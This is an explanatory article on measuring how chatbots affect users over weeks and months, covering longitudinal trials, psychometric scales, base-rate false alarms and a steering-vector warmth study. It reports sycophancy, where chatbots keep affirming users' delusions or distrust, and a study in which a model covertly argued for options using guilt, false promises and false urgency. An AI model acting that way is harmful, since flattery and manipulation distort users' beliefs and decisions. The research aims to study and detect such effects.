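# Measuring the long-term effects of AI systems on people and society

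## Why some effects of AI appear only with time

Long-term effects of AI systems are changes in users' feelings, skills, beliefs, health and relationships that build up with continued use. Most research so far concerns chatbots such as ChatGPT. Before release, companies test chatbots mostly on single answers or conversations, so they can miss changes in users that take weeks or months to appear. To detect these changes, researchers use social science methods for following people over time and separating causes from coincidences. They also use the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes how a quantity changes from one moment to the next and when a small change can have a large effect.

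*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a position paper led from Google, illustrates the problem with a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. If all ten mentions occur in one conversation, the person may just be curious about the subject, but the same ten spread over ten weekly conversations may indicate a more dangerous pattern. The amount of text is about the same in both cases, and only the elapsed time differs. A safety check that looks only at the text cannot detect that difference, and a test of one conversation lacks the information too. The example is hypothetical and sets no clinical threshold, since ten mentions within an hour can also come from someone in acute distress.

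A *longitudinal effect* is a change in people that appears, or becomes pronounced, only with continued use of a system. A *session* is one uninterrupted conversation between a user and a system. *Dose* is how strongly the system shows the behaviour under study, such as warmth or flattery, while *exposure* is how often and for how long a person uses the system. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied dose and exposure in trials with British adults. Participants found warmer chatbots more engaging than colder ones, but the gap shrank from 11 percentage points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth, so a test of only one session would have overstated the appeal of warmth.

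### Four classes of effect, and effects on groups

Mitchell and colleagues sort longitudinal effects into four classes. *Socio-affective* effects concern emotions and relationships, as when a user comes to depend on a chatbot for comfort and sees less of friends. *Cognitive* effects concern thinking and skill. For example, a writer who hands every first draft to a chatbot may lose the ability to produce one, and the loss won't be visible in any single session because it comes from missed practice. Similarly, people who follow satellite navigation can lose some of their skill at finding their way. *Epistemic* effects concern beliefs, values and goals. Someone's political views might shift over many sessions, in steps too small for a manipulation detector to flag. *Clinical* effects concern mental health and compulsive use, as when a person chats for longer every month and finds it harder to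 stop.

The categories of effects overlap. When a chatbot keeps affirming a user's delusion, Mitchell and colleagues classify the effect as epistemic, though a psychiatrist would surely call it clinical too. Such affirmation is an extreme case of *sycophancy*, a system's tendency to affirm a user's views or actions whether or not that is warranted.

The list also contains only harms, although the definition of a longitudinal effect covers benefits too. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that repeated use can also strengthen learning or provide support, and they cite studies in which people felt less lonely just after using an AI companion. A change in a user is therefore not evidence of harm by itself. An investigator has to specify which outcome would count as harmful and then examine whether using the system contributes to it.

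Other effects concern groups. If someone starts confiding in a chatbot and calls an old friend less often, the friend loses company, even if they have never used the system. This is a *spillover*, an effect of one person's use on people who were not assigned to use the system. Groups can also change because many people use the same product. If millions take advice from one chatbot, their opinions may grow more alike even though no one person's opinions change much.

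### What single-session tests leave out

In a typical safety test, the tester submits prepared prompts, and people or another language model grade the replies for toxic language, falsehoods or dangerous instructions. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) observes that most such benchmarks for chatbots treat each prompt and its reply as an independent pair. According to an overview by CREST, a British centre for security research, titled *The growing importance of AI evaluation in addressing security risks*, 85.6% of evaluations examine what models can do, 5.3% human interaction and 9.1% wider impact on society.

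Exam-style tests grade a model's text, but the effects in question occur in people. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes this difficulty in terms of *constructs*, which are qualities, such as loneliness or trust, that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from answers, text or behaviour. Finding manipulative language in a reply does not establish that the reply changed anyone's decision. Similarly, a model that produces falsehoods does little damage if its users notice and reject them.

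Li and colleagues describe an effect on a user that tests of individual outputs would miss. The user repeatedly asks an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each time, the assistant acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible reading of the quarrel and breaks no rules. But over many sessions it keeps validating the same account, and the user finds other explanations harder to consider. Grading longer conversations does not solve this problem if the grader still labels only the final answer. Li and colleagues present this as a scenario to investigate and make no claim about how often it happens.

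Fixed tests also treat the user as fixed. Ibrahim and colleagues object that researchers and paid online workers write most test prompts, as if one "universal" person used every chatbot. They note that people differ in expertise, state of mind and dialect, and that models adapt their replies to some of those differences. A person's goals also shift over several months with age, work and circumstances. The chatbot may contribute to that shift, so a person's later questions may depend partly on its earlier answers. Many methods for training language models also treat users as fixed, because they optimise for the preferences people express at one moment. Mitchell and colleagues add that language models reason poorly about the passage of time, even when the dates are available, and want developers to test for that too.

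Effects on how people interact with each other are harder to measure. A careful month-long study of individual users can measure whether they become more dependent on AI and still miss a change in how a profession works or how a group of friends keeps in touch. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their proposal.

This supports the argument that Li and colleagues call *trajectory neglect*, that finding no problems in sampled outputs is not evidence about sustained use. It does not prove that long-term harm is common. There is also direct evidence that users' attitudes change between sessions. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, participants in every experimental group found the chatbot more competent and useful over successive sessions and felt closer to it, a change that a one-session study could not have recorded. The rise was similar in all groups,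 so it cannot be attributed to personalisation, and familiarity may account for part of it.

### From recommender systems to chatbots

Researchers studied how a system and its user change each other in recommender systems before they studied it in chatbots. Recommender systems select which videos, articles or products a person sees. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user's interest in a topic as a number that changes after every recommendation. In the paper's simulations, the number rises when the user clicks and falls when the user ignores the item. The system uses the same clicks to choose what to recommend next.

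A group at the AI company DeepMind separated echo chambers from filter bubbles, which public debate tends to merge. They use "echo chamber" for the reinforcement of a person's interest by repeated exposure, and "filter bubble" for the narrow selection that a recommendation system serves. They proved that, under mild assumptions, a user's interest in an item that keeps coming back drifts without limit towards fascination or aversion, and that the system affects only the speed. In simulations with invented users, interest became extreme quickly when the system always showed the items that currently interested the user most, and slowly when it chose items at random. They recommend steadily supplying new items so that none has to return indefinitely.

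Real people's interests may grow less explosively. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) points to evidence that users soon tire of very similar content, which lowers their interest in it, and Jiang and colleagues themselves report that field studies of echo chambers have conflicting results. Their lasting contribution was a way to state the question. If a system gives a person what they want, and doing so changes what they want, the system is causing a *preference shift*, a change in the wants by which people judge the system. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) continues this work with a method that replaces the random sequence of clicks with a smoother process to find where user and system end up in the long run.

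Chatbots may create a stronger feedback loop with users than recommenders do. A recommender mostly chooses among existing items, whereas a chatbot writes its reply to fit the user's last objection, can ask for more information, and may carry what it learns into the next session. Li and colleagues call this a hypothesis about design, since nobody has compared the strength of the effect in the two kinds of system.

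In May 2024, Ibrahim and colleagues proposed in *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* that testers study one person and one model together. Testers would first decide which harm they are looking for, then in what setting people use the system, and then which measurements would reveal the harm. A review of 21 earlier studies found that most had people only read a model's output or chat without a set task, and that few chose participants to represent a particular population. The 2025 version adds that testers should trace the whole path from a property of the model, through its behaviour, to a measurable change in the user. A study in which people respond to single replies is still static, but an automated test with a *simulated user*, a language model instructed to play a person, can count as interactive if researchers check the results against real users. Ibrahim and colleagues would also keep cheap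 fixed tests, because once an experiment has linked a pattern of language to an effect on people, developers can test for that pattern alone.

Also in 2025, Schwartz and colleagues looked beyond the individual user to society. They distinguish first-order effects, the immediate outputs of a system, from second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of its use, and third-order effects, the broader changes that may result from AI's role in society. How often an assistant gives the right answer is a first-order question. Whether assistants improve the quality of people's work is a second-order question, and how the resulting gains will transform whole categories of employment is a third-order one. Testing practice has changed slowly, and in March 2026 *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* still described it as centred on isolated outputs and static benchmarks.

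Mitchell and colleagues ask their own field, language processing, to build three things it lacks: measures of how people change as they talk with models, collections of conversations that span long periods, and training methods that account for long-term harm as well as immediate approval. Researchers often give language models questionnaires designed to measure human personality. Mitchell and colleagues would give these questionnaires only to people and treat the model as an intervention, like a drug in a medical trial, measuring its effects on the people who use it. Their paper contains no new experiment, and they acknowledge serious obstacles. Companies own most of the conversations, questionnaires may lose their validity in a new setting or another culture, and monitoring people's chats for months to protect them threatens their privacy.

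### Ideas from social science

Typing shows why cause and effect are hard to separate. *Accounting for Within- AND Between-Subject Effects* (2019) gives an example in which people who type faster than others make fewer errors, yet each person makes more errors when typing faster than their own usual speed. The first pattern is a *difference between persons* and the second a *change within a person*, and both are true of the same data. A slow typist advised to speed up because of the first pattern would make more errors.

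Practice is a likely reason for the reversal, since experienced typists are both quick and accurate. Statisticians call it *confounding* when a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. The standard remedy is *random assignment*. A researcher tosses a coin for each typist to decide whether to ask them to hurry or to keep their normal pace. The two groups then have roughly equal numbers of experienced typists, so a clear difference in errors must come from either speed or chance.

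The same problem arises when a study finds that heavy users of a chatbot are lonelier than light users. The loneliness may have come first, or an event such as a bereavement might have both isolated people and led them to use the chatbot. Li and colleagues note that even when a person grows more isolated during use, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the person may be using it because they are isolated, or both. Following the same people over time rules out stable differences between them, such as personality, as the explanation, but a lost job or a move to another city can still change both mood and chatbot use.

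Comparing people with themselves over time can give a different result from comparing them with one another. In *Association Between the Severity of Depressive Symptoms and Human-Smartphone Interactions*, people reported more loss of interest when they used fewer apps than usual, but habitually using fewer apps than other people had no significant link to loss of interest. Where random assignment is impossible, *A guide to improve your causal inferences from observational data* recommends measuring the same construct repeatedly in the same people, taking the order of events into account, and using a statistical method that separates changes within a person from differences between people. An average can still hide a small group of users who are doing badly, but when researchers search through many subgroups after the fact, some will look alarming by chance.

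### Ideas from dynamical systems

In the talk *AGI-Complete Evaluation*, Joel Leibo imagines a part of London where restaurant tables are scarce. A diner tells an AI assistant to reserve tables at many restaurants, then keeps one and cancels the rest. The share of diners who do this is a *state variable*, a quantity that describes a person or group at a given moment and can change from one moment to the next. A rise in this share can lead to a further rise, because every extra booking leaves fewer tables for other diners and gives them more reason to do the same. This is a *feedback loop*, in which a change has effects that in turn strengthen or weaken it. The booking loop strengthens the change, but a loop can also weaken one, as when people watch more similar videos, get bored and then watch fewer.

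Before AI assistants, any diner could have overbooked by telephone, but hardly anyone did because the calls took so much effort. If a few people had tried it for a week, they would probably have given up. This low rate of overbooking was an *attractor*, a state to which a system returns after small disturbances. As the effort falls, diners at first behave much as before. Then booking becomes so easy that overbooking benefits even someone who is the only one doing it, and the old attractor disappears. That level of effort is a *tipping point*, a value of some condition at which the set of attractors changes, so that a small further change can move the system far. Restaurants respond by charging cancellation fees or no longer taking bookings by phone, and a new arrangement takes hold. Leibo expects such shifts to take months or a few years, the pace at which people change their habits, and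 he stresses that the new arrangement can be better than the old one as well as worse.

The same terms can describe a single user. The state variable might be the user's confidence in a mistaken belief, with a sycophantic chatbot reinforcing that confidence in a feedback loop. Mitchell and colleagues propose converting long conversation records into series of numbers and looking for users who are accelerating towards an unsafe attractor. They note that clinical researchers already model some mental disorders as sets of symptoms that reinforce one another. The proposal assumes that a person's mood or belief has distinct stable states, and that these states show in what the person types. The restaurant analogy cannot establish either assumption, and users may have symptoms they don't mention.

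## What is measured, and how well

Since users may not mention their symptoms in a chat, researchers usually ask about them directly. A *scale* is a fixed set of questions or statements, called items, whose answers add up to a score. *Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026) uses the PHQ-2, a screen for depression, as an example. It has two items: how often in the past two weeks the person had little interest or pleasure in doing things, and how often they felt down, depressed or hopeless. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total runs from 0 to 6.

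Scales for loneliness, emotional dependence and trust work the same way. The items below are invented examples in the style of such scales.

| Construct | Sample item | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loneliness | How often do you feel that you have nobody to talk to? | Never to always |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | I would be upset if I could not talk to the chatbot for a week. | Strongly disagree to strongly agree |
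| Trust in a system | I can count on the system's answers when a decision matters. | Strongly disagree to strongly agree |

Mitchell and colleagues list long-established scales for loneliness, attachment and mental workload, along with newer ones for compulsive chatbot use and emotional attachment to chatbots. Researchers can use the older scales to compare chatbot users with people who have never used a chatbot. The newer scales fit the subject better but have not been tested for as long.

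It is hard to remember two weeks of moods accurately. Short daily surveys reduce this problem by prompting people on their phones, often at random moments, to answer a few questions about how they feel right then. Psychologists call this *ecological momentary assessment*. Low and colleagues mention that the same random prompts could be used to collect journal entries, which would provide text from ordinary life. But people skip prompts when they are busy, asleep or upset, so their worst hours may be missing from the data. Frequent questions about loneliness could also make people dwell on it.

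Records of behaviour don't depend on people's memory or honesty. A company's logs show how long someone chatted and at what time of night, but not whether they wanted help with homework or comfort after a breakup. Researchers can also set tests. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that use self-reports and studies that use tests. In one, frequent ChatGPT users reported memory difficulties, but people can report only the difficulties they notice. In another, students solved more mathematics problems with GPT-4 but did worse than a control group when they later worked alone. A test taken with the chatbot available would have missed that loss. To judge whether people rely on a system appropriately, researchers also need to know when its answers were right.

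### Measuring the same person again

A scale is *reliable* if it gives consistent results. To check a scale for repeated use, researchers usually give it to the same people twice, within a period too short for the construct to change much. If the gap is too long, real change lowers the agreement between the two results and makes a good scale look unreliable.

A scale can be reliable enough for comparing groups and still be too noisy for tracking one person. Suppose loneliness scores have a standard deviation (a measure of the spread between people) of 10 points and a reliability of 0.8, so 20% of their variance is noise. The typical error in one score is then 10 × √0.2, or about 4.5 points. A change from week 1 to week 12 includes the errors of two scores, so its typical error is 4.5 × √2, or about 6.3 points. One user's score would have to move by more than 12 points before noise became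 an unlikely explanation. The average change across 400 users has a typical error from this noise of only about 0.3 points, because most individual errors cancel out.

Errors that push everyone in the same direction do not cancel out. Take the item "The chatbot understands me". In week 1 a user may take it to mean that the chatbot interprets questions correctly, and in week 12 that it knows them as a person. A simple model of the answer is

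answer = *b* + *s* × construct + error

where *b* is the starting level of the answers and *s* is how strongly they follow the construct. Scores from week 1 and week 12 are comparable only if *b* and *s* have stayed about the same, a condition that psychologists call *measurement invariance*. If *b* rises by half a point, the average answer rises by half a point even though nobody's feelings have changed. With several items per construct, researchers can test for this by checking whether one item has drifted away from the others. The test works less well if all the items drift together.

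People may also change the standard by which they judge themselves, which psychologists call *response shift*. Someone who has talked to a chatbot every evening for three months may come to regard one phone call a week from a friend as plenty of company. Their loneliness score then falls even though they see fewer people. Researchers sometimes ask participants in week 12 to rate their week-1 selves again by their current standard, but the answer then depends on memory. A control group removes shifts that happen equally in both groups, but not those the chatbot causes, which are the most likely to matter here. If researchers also counted calls and visits, they could at least see when loneliness scores and social contact fall together.

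A test should also work the same way for people of different ages, genders and cultures, unless the construct itself differs between them. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a Western bias both in existing scales and in attempts to turn them into text measures. Even when the items are translated, people in different places may express distress differently or avoid the ends of an answer scale, so researchers need to repeat the invariance check in each population before they compare averages.

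### Scoring what users write

Questionnaires are a burden when repeated every week, and the conversations already exist. Researchers can therefore have a language model estimate a construct from a user's messages. Low and colleagues give a sample prompt, and the procedure for following someone over time could go like this:

1. Define the construct and give examples. In the sample prompt, loneliness is an unpleasant state in which someone's relationships fall short of the ones they want, with "no one to talk to" as an example.
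2. Give the model the user's text and ask for a score from 0 to 1, along with the words that support it.
3. Check the output. The sample text is by someone who feels alone, finds therapy useless and says that no one cares. The sample output gives loneliness a score of 0.84 and lists "feeling all alone" as evidence.
4. Repeat this for every session and combine the scores by week.
5. Compare the weekly scores with something outside the text, such as a questionnaire or a clinician's judgement.

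The same method can label single messages, for example as delusional. Developers often skip most of step 5. According to Low and colleagues, psychologists publish text scorers after checking little more than agreement with human labels, though they would never publish a questionnaire without testing its reliability and validity. Low and colleagues call this double standard "psychometric bias", an existing term.

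Their own experiments show that a scorer can do well on that check and still miss obvious expressions of what it is meant to detect. Low and colleagues tested several scorers on conversations from Crisis Text Line, an American counselling service, where counsellors had labelled each conversation by issue, such as self-harm, grief or bullying. A common measure of success is the *AUC*, the probability that a scorer ranks a random conversation about the issue above a random one about something else. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They then ran a second test with words and phrases that clinicians considered obvious signs of each issue, such as "anorexia" for eating problems. One scorer, which compared each text with a single typical phrase, had an average AUC of 0.82 but recognised only 51% of the obvious expressions. Another, which used the same clinical word list as the test,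 had the same AUC and recognised all of them. The shared list makes that perfect result less impressive, but the AUC alone would still have made the two scorers look equally good.

Larger language models did better. On Reddit posts, GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.91 and recognised 94% of the obvious expressions. Newer models would probably improve on this, but a model can read the text accurately and still misjudge the person who wrote it. A user may write about a friend's suicidal thoughts or their own past ones, and Low and colleagues count mistaking these for a present risk among a scorer's more reasonable errors. A depressed user may also write only about unrelated topics, such as spreadsheets. The words a model lists as evidence can help a human check the score, though they may not be what produced it.

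Low and colleagues note that slight changes to a prompt can alter a model's performance considerably. If researchers score text repeatedly during a study and change the prompt or model partway through, the resulting change in scores may look like a change in users. Saving the text and scoring all of it at the end with the same prompt and model is safer.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute many weak measurements to developers, who often go straight from a broad idea to a test without defining the idea. They adapt a framework from political science to separate four levels. For dependence on a chatbot, the first would be the *background concept*, everything that people might mean by the word. The second is the *systematised concept*, an explicit definition, perhaps distress when the chatbot is unavailable together with failed attempts to use it less. The third is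 the *measurement instrument*, such as a questionnaire or a scoring prompt, and the fourth is the resulting scores. If two teams disagree about how many users are dependent, separating these levels helps them find out whether they defined dependence differently or measured it badly. It also lets users and clinicians object to a definition before an engineer turns it into code.

Wallach and colleagues describe agreement with labelled data as a very narrow test of validity, and list seven kinds of evidence to look for. A dependence score should look reasonable to people who know the subject (*face validity*) and cover the important parts of the concept (*content validity*). It should agree with an established measure of dependence (*convergent validity*) but not simply track low mood or hours of use (*discriminant validity*). It should fit what researchers already know about dependence (*hypothesis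 validity*) and predict related events outside the score, such as a failed attempt to quit (*predictive validity*). *Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people act on the scores, for example if a company locks lonely users out of a service that was helping them. A score that is valid for one use may not be valid for another. Most Crisis Text Line users are under 25 and female, so a scorer that works on their messages needs new checks before anyone applies it to retired men who chat about gardening.

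Low and colleagues mention a stricter test: change what the score is meant to measure and see whether the score changes too. Researchers would randomly assign people either a relaxing task or one that makes them anxious, then immediately ask them to write about their feelings. A valid anxiety score should be lower in the relaxed group. Researchers can easily do this for a passing mood, but they could not ethically make people dependent on a chatbot to test a scale.

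### Rare conditions and false alarms

Even a valid detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 1 in 1,000 users has a serious condition. A detector has a *sensitivity* of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of those who have the condition, and a *specificity* of 95%, meaning that it correctly leaves 95% of the others unflagged. Among 100,000 users, the numbers are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
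| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Have the condition | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Do not have it | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,075 | 94,925 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 5,075 flagged users, about 1.6%, have the condition. The *base rate*, the share of users who have the condition, is so low that even a small error rate among healthy users produces far more false flags than there are correct ones. For half of the flags to be correct, specificity would have to be about 99.92%.

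Weekly screening increases the number of false alarms. If errors were independent from week to week, 46% of healthy users would receive at least one flag within 12 weeks. Real errors would partly repeat, since someone who jokes darkly one week will probably do so the next. Requiring two flags helps if the two tests err independently. About 20% of users flagged twice would then have the condition, but the detector would miss 36% of true cases.

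Trends are also hard to see. If the condition became twice as common, the share of flagged users would rise only from 5.08% to 5.15%. A drop in specificity from 95% to 94.9%, perhaps because slang had changed, would raise it more. A company that tracked only the number of flags could miss a real doubling or report one that hadn't happened.

Low and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem when they tried to predict which crisis conversations would end with a request for emergency services. In their test data, 206 of 2,358 conversations (about 9%) did, and the group without an intervention contained only people with suicidal thoughts but no plan. They caution that predictions of rare events often have low *precision*, the share of flags that are correct. Whether such a detector is still worth using depends on what follows a flag, since sending the police to someone's home by mistake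 can do much more harm than showing them a helpline number.

### Attempts to manipulate, and their success

Scoring the chatbot's messages is easier than scoring the user's, because the behaviour being scored is in the text, but it doesn't show the effect on the user. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both how often a model uses manipulative techniques (*propensity*) and how often people then change their beliefs or behaviour (*efficacy*). The researchers, from Google DeepMind, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

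Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100. A third of them then read one-sided information cards. The others chatted with the model for at least five exchanges while it argued for one option without disclosing that this was its goal. In half of these chats, the researchers also instructed it to use manipulative techniques. Participants then rated their view again and faced choices that appeared to have real consequences. In the policy experiment, they could sign a petition or donate some of their bonus payment to a campaign group, which the researchers later revealed was fictitious.

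To measure propensity, a second language model searched the replies for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. The researchers checked this judge against 5,401 human annotations, but only on policy conversations, so they used it only on those. The judge found at least one technique in 30.3% of replies when the first model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not.

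This large difference in propensity did not come with a similarly large difference in efficacy. In the policy experiment, both versions of the chatbot changed more beliefs and gained more petition signatures than the cards, but they did not differ significantly from each other. In the other two subjects, the explicit instructions worked better on some measures, such as reversing people's preference between supplements. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in the intended direction, and disparaging other groups with more. These correlations were not corrected for the number of comparisons, and a model may appeal to fear because the person is already resisting.

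A count of manipulative phrases is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what happens to people. Those measurements are not enough on their own either, because people can change their minds for good reasons. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive" efficacy because it cannot separate the effect of manipulation from that of sound arguments. They also regard an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as a harm in itself, even if it fails, which is a reason to keep counting attempts.

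Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more likely to commit money or take another step on policy and health, but their existing beliefs strengthened less. A study that measured only opinions would therefore have ranked the countries differently from one that measured only actions. Some of the difference may come from the measures, since bonuses of 180 rupees and 3 pounds may not be worth the same to the people giving them up.

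Each participant had only one conversation, so the experiments cannot show whether the effects last or accumulate. A longitudinal version would have to measure both quantities repeatedly, because users might learn to recognise a technique or come to trust the system that uses it.

### The dispute over addiction and attachment

Researchers disagree about whether some heavy chatbot users are addicted. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Reddit posts to study the symptoms and causes of chatbot addiction, and presented the work at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. According to the University of British Columbia's summary, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, they compared 334 posts by people who called themselves addicted, or worried that they might be, with six components of behavioural addiction, including relapse and conflict with other parts of life. They found three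 patterns: role play in fantasy worlds, emotional attachment to the chatbot as a friend or partner, and endless rounds of questions and answers. Some users couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot, felt anxious when they tried to quit, or said that their work or relationships had suffered, and one kept deleting and reinstalling the app.

UBC says chatbot addiction is not yet a clinical diagnosis, though the study's senior author, Dongwook Yoon, calls it a growing problem and criticises researchers who deny it is real.

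The posts are good evidence that some people struggle to control their chatbot use and suffer from it. They cannot show how common this is, because the team selected posts by people who already suspected they were addicted. They also cannot show that chatbots caused the distress, since loneliness was among the contributing factors and may have come first. If it did, taking away the chatbot would remove a symptom, or even a source of support, without relieving the loneliness.

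Existing scales do not settle which chatbot users have a problem. If researchers replace "gambling" with "chatting" in a gambling questionnaire, some people will score highly, but interpreting their scores the same way assumes that the two problems have the same structure. Agreeing with "I think about it when I am not using it" may indicate compulsion in a gambler but only enthusiasm in someone writing a novel with a chatbot. "Attachment" is also ambiguous, since it can mean fondness or a bond in which a person turns to the chatbot for safety and suffers when separated from it. A scale that mixes these meanings would count many contented users as having a problem.

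The strongest evidence for chatbot addiction would be a group of people whose loss of control persists for months, harms their lives and isn't better explained by depression, loneliness or another condition. Clinicians would have to identify these people by interview, without knowing their questionnaire scores, and researchers would have to compare them with heavy users who have no problems. Until such studies exist, researchers can separately record hours of use, failed attempts to cut down, distress when the chatbot is unavailable, and lost sleep or work. These measurements are useful whether or not addiction is the right diagnosis.

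## Randomised trials that follow users for weeks

To test whether a chatbot causes loneliness or lost sleep, researchers use the same design as a drug trial. They randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot, or to no chatbot, and follow them for several weeks. They do this because even an accurate measure of either problem cannot show that a chatbot caused it.

### The design, step by step

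Researchers first decide what to vary between the randomly assigned groups. This can be the chatbot's behaviour (warm or cold, flattering or neutral), the topic of conversation, or whether participants have access to AI. Ideally nothing else differs, but this is difficult with language models because changing the tone often changes the content too.

The comparison group determines what the result means. If people with a flattering chatbot end up lonelier than people with a neutral one, flattery is the likely cause. Both groups may still be less lonely than they would have been without a chatbot, and only a group without one could show that. But people in such a group know they are missing out, which can affect their answers. Some trials therefore put them on a *waiting list* and promise them access later.

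Participants in a typical trial complete a survey before anyone uses the system (the *baseline*), short ratings after each session, a longer survey every week and a final survey, sometimes with a follow-up some weeks later. Many researchers also *preregister* a trial by publishing the main outcomes and the planned analysis in advance, so that they cannot pick the most striking result afterwards.

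Twenty ratings from one person tell researchers less than one rating from each of twenty people, because someone who likes the chatbot on Monday will probably like it on Tuesday. A *mixed-effects model* allows for this by giving each participant their own starting level and their own rate of change. In a simple form it is

*Y*ᵢₜ = *β*₀ + *β*₁*T*ᵢ + *β*₂*t* + *β*₃(*T*ᵢ × *t*) + *u*₀ᵢ + *u*₁ᵢ*t* + *ε*ᵢₜ

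| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| *Y*ᵢₜ | Person *i*'s rating at time *t* |
| *β*₀ | The average rating in the comparison group at the start |
| *β*₁*T*ᵢ | The difference between the groups at the start (*T* is 1 in the treatment group and 0 in the comparison group) |
| *β*₂*t* | The change in the comparison group as time passes |
| *β*₃(*T*ᵢ × *t*) | The extra change in the treatment group as time passes |
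| *u*₀ᵢ | How far person *i* starts above or below the group's average |
| *u*₁ᵢ*t* | How far person *i*'s own trend departs from the group's |
| *ε*ᵢₜ | The remaining noise in a single rating |

Kirk and colleagues used a larger version of this model, and their engagement results illustrate its terms. *T* is 1 for a warm chatbot and 0 for a cold one, and the first session is *t* = 0. Engagement ratings for warm chatbots started 11 points higher on a 100-point scale, so *β*₁ is 11. Ratings for cold chatbots rose by 0.19 points per session, so *β*₂ is 0.19. Ratings for warm ones fell by 0.17 points per session, so *β*₃ is −0.17 − 0.19, or −0.36. At the twentieth session (*t* = 19), the gap is 11 − 0.36 × 19, or about 4 points.

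*β*₃ is the coefficient on the *treatment-by-time term*. In this example, the first rating came after the first conversation, so *β*₁ measures the immediate effect of warmth and *β*₃ measures how that effect changes with exposure. In trials that start with a baseline survey instead, random assignment should make *β*₁ close to zero, and *β*₃ measures the whole effect, including any part that appeared on the first day and never grew. A significant treatment-by-time term is therefore not always evidence that an effect builds up.

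### Text, voice and time spent

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice). The main outcomes were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive or harmful use of it. The researchers came from MIT and OpenAI, and OpenAI also analysed its own usage logs.

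On average, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less after four weeks. Every group used ChatGPT, so neither change can be attributed to it. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the change of season could have produced both.

The randomised comparisons are between the nine groups. In the March 2025 version, people assigned to either voice were less lonely and less dependent at the end than people assigned to text, after adjusting for how many minutes a day each person chatted. That adjustment weakens the comparison, because the assignment itself changed how long people chatted. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.56 and engaging-voice users 6.16. Someone who chats for six minutes a day is a keen text user but an ordinary engaging-voice user, so comparing people at equal minutes brings back the differences between them that random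 assignment had removed. A later abstract, titled *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the experimental conditions.

Even a clear difference between text and voice would have been hard to interpret, because OpenAI's voice modes had different instructions from the text mode and changed what the chatbot said as well as how it sounded. An automated classifier found empathetic wording in 47% of the chatbot's text messages, 43% of its messages in the engaging voice and 29% of those in the neutral voice.

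The result that drew the most attention was a correlation. People who chatted for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and with less social contact, even after adjustment for their starting scores. The trial did not assign how long people chatted, so lonelier people may have chatted more. Adjusting for starting scores removes only part of this problem. The scores are partly noise, so some of the original difference between people remains. They also miss later events, such as a break-up in the second week, which would raise both loneliness and chatting. For dependence, the "starting" score came after a week of use, when an early effect could already have occurred.

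The trial also provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours, because participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28. To find out whether time spent with a chatbot causes harm, researchers would have to assign that time, for example by giving random groups different daily limits.

### Warmth as a dose

Kirk and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted to vary a chatbot's warmth by precise amounts. Written instructions such as "be friendly" are imprecise, and a user can undo them by asking the chatbot to behave differently, so the team used a *steering vector*, a list of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its replies in a chosen direction.

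As a language model processes text, it represents the text at each layer as long lists of numbers called activations. If *h* is the activation at one layer and *v* is the steering vector, steering replaces *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + *λv*

where *λ* is the dose. A positive *λ* makes the model warmer, a negative one makes it colder, and zero leaves it unchanged. The team built the vector in four steps:

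1. They used language models to write pairs of replies to the same message. One reply was relationship-seeking, with humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and interest in the user. The other was formal and detached.
2. They searched for a *v* that made the warm reply more likely and the cold reply less likely when they added it, and did the reverse when they subtracted it.
3. They tried many layers and strengths and kept a combination that changed warmth a lot and coherence little. This was layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta.
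4. They had 297 people rate conversations at different doses. Perceived warmth rose in a roughly straight line with *λ*.

Strong steering was harder to override than written instructions. When simulated users asked for a change of style halfway through a conversation, warmth scores moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale under strong steering, and by about 4 points when written instructions set the style.

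In automated tests, raising *λ* from −1.5 to 1.5 also increased the share of sycophantic answers from 37% to 89%. The trial used only the range from −1 to 1, but people with warmer chatbots probably still received more flattery, so the trial cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

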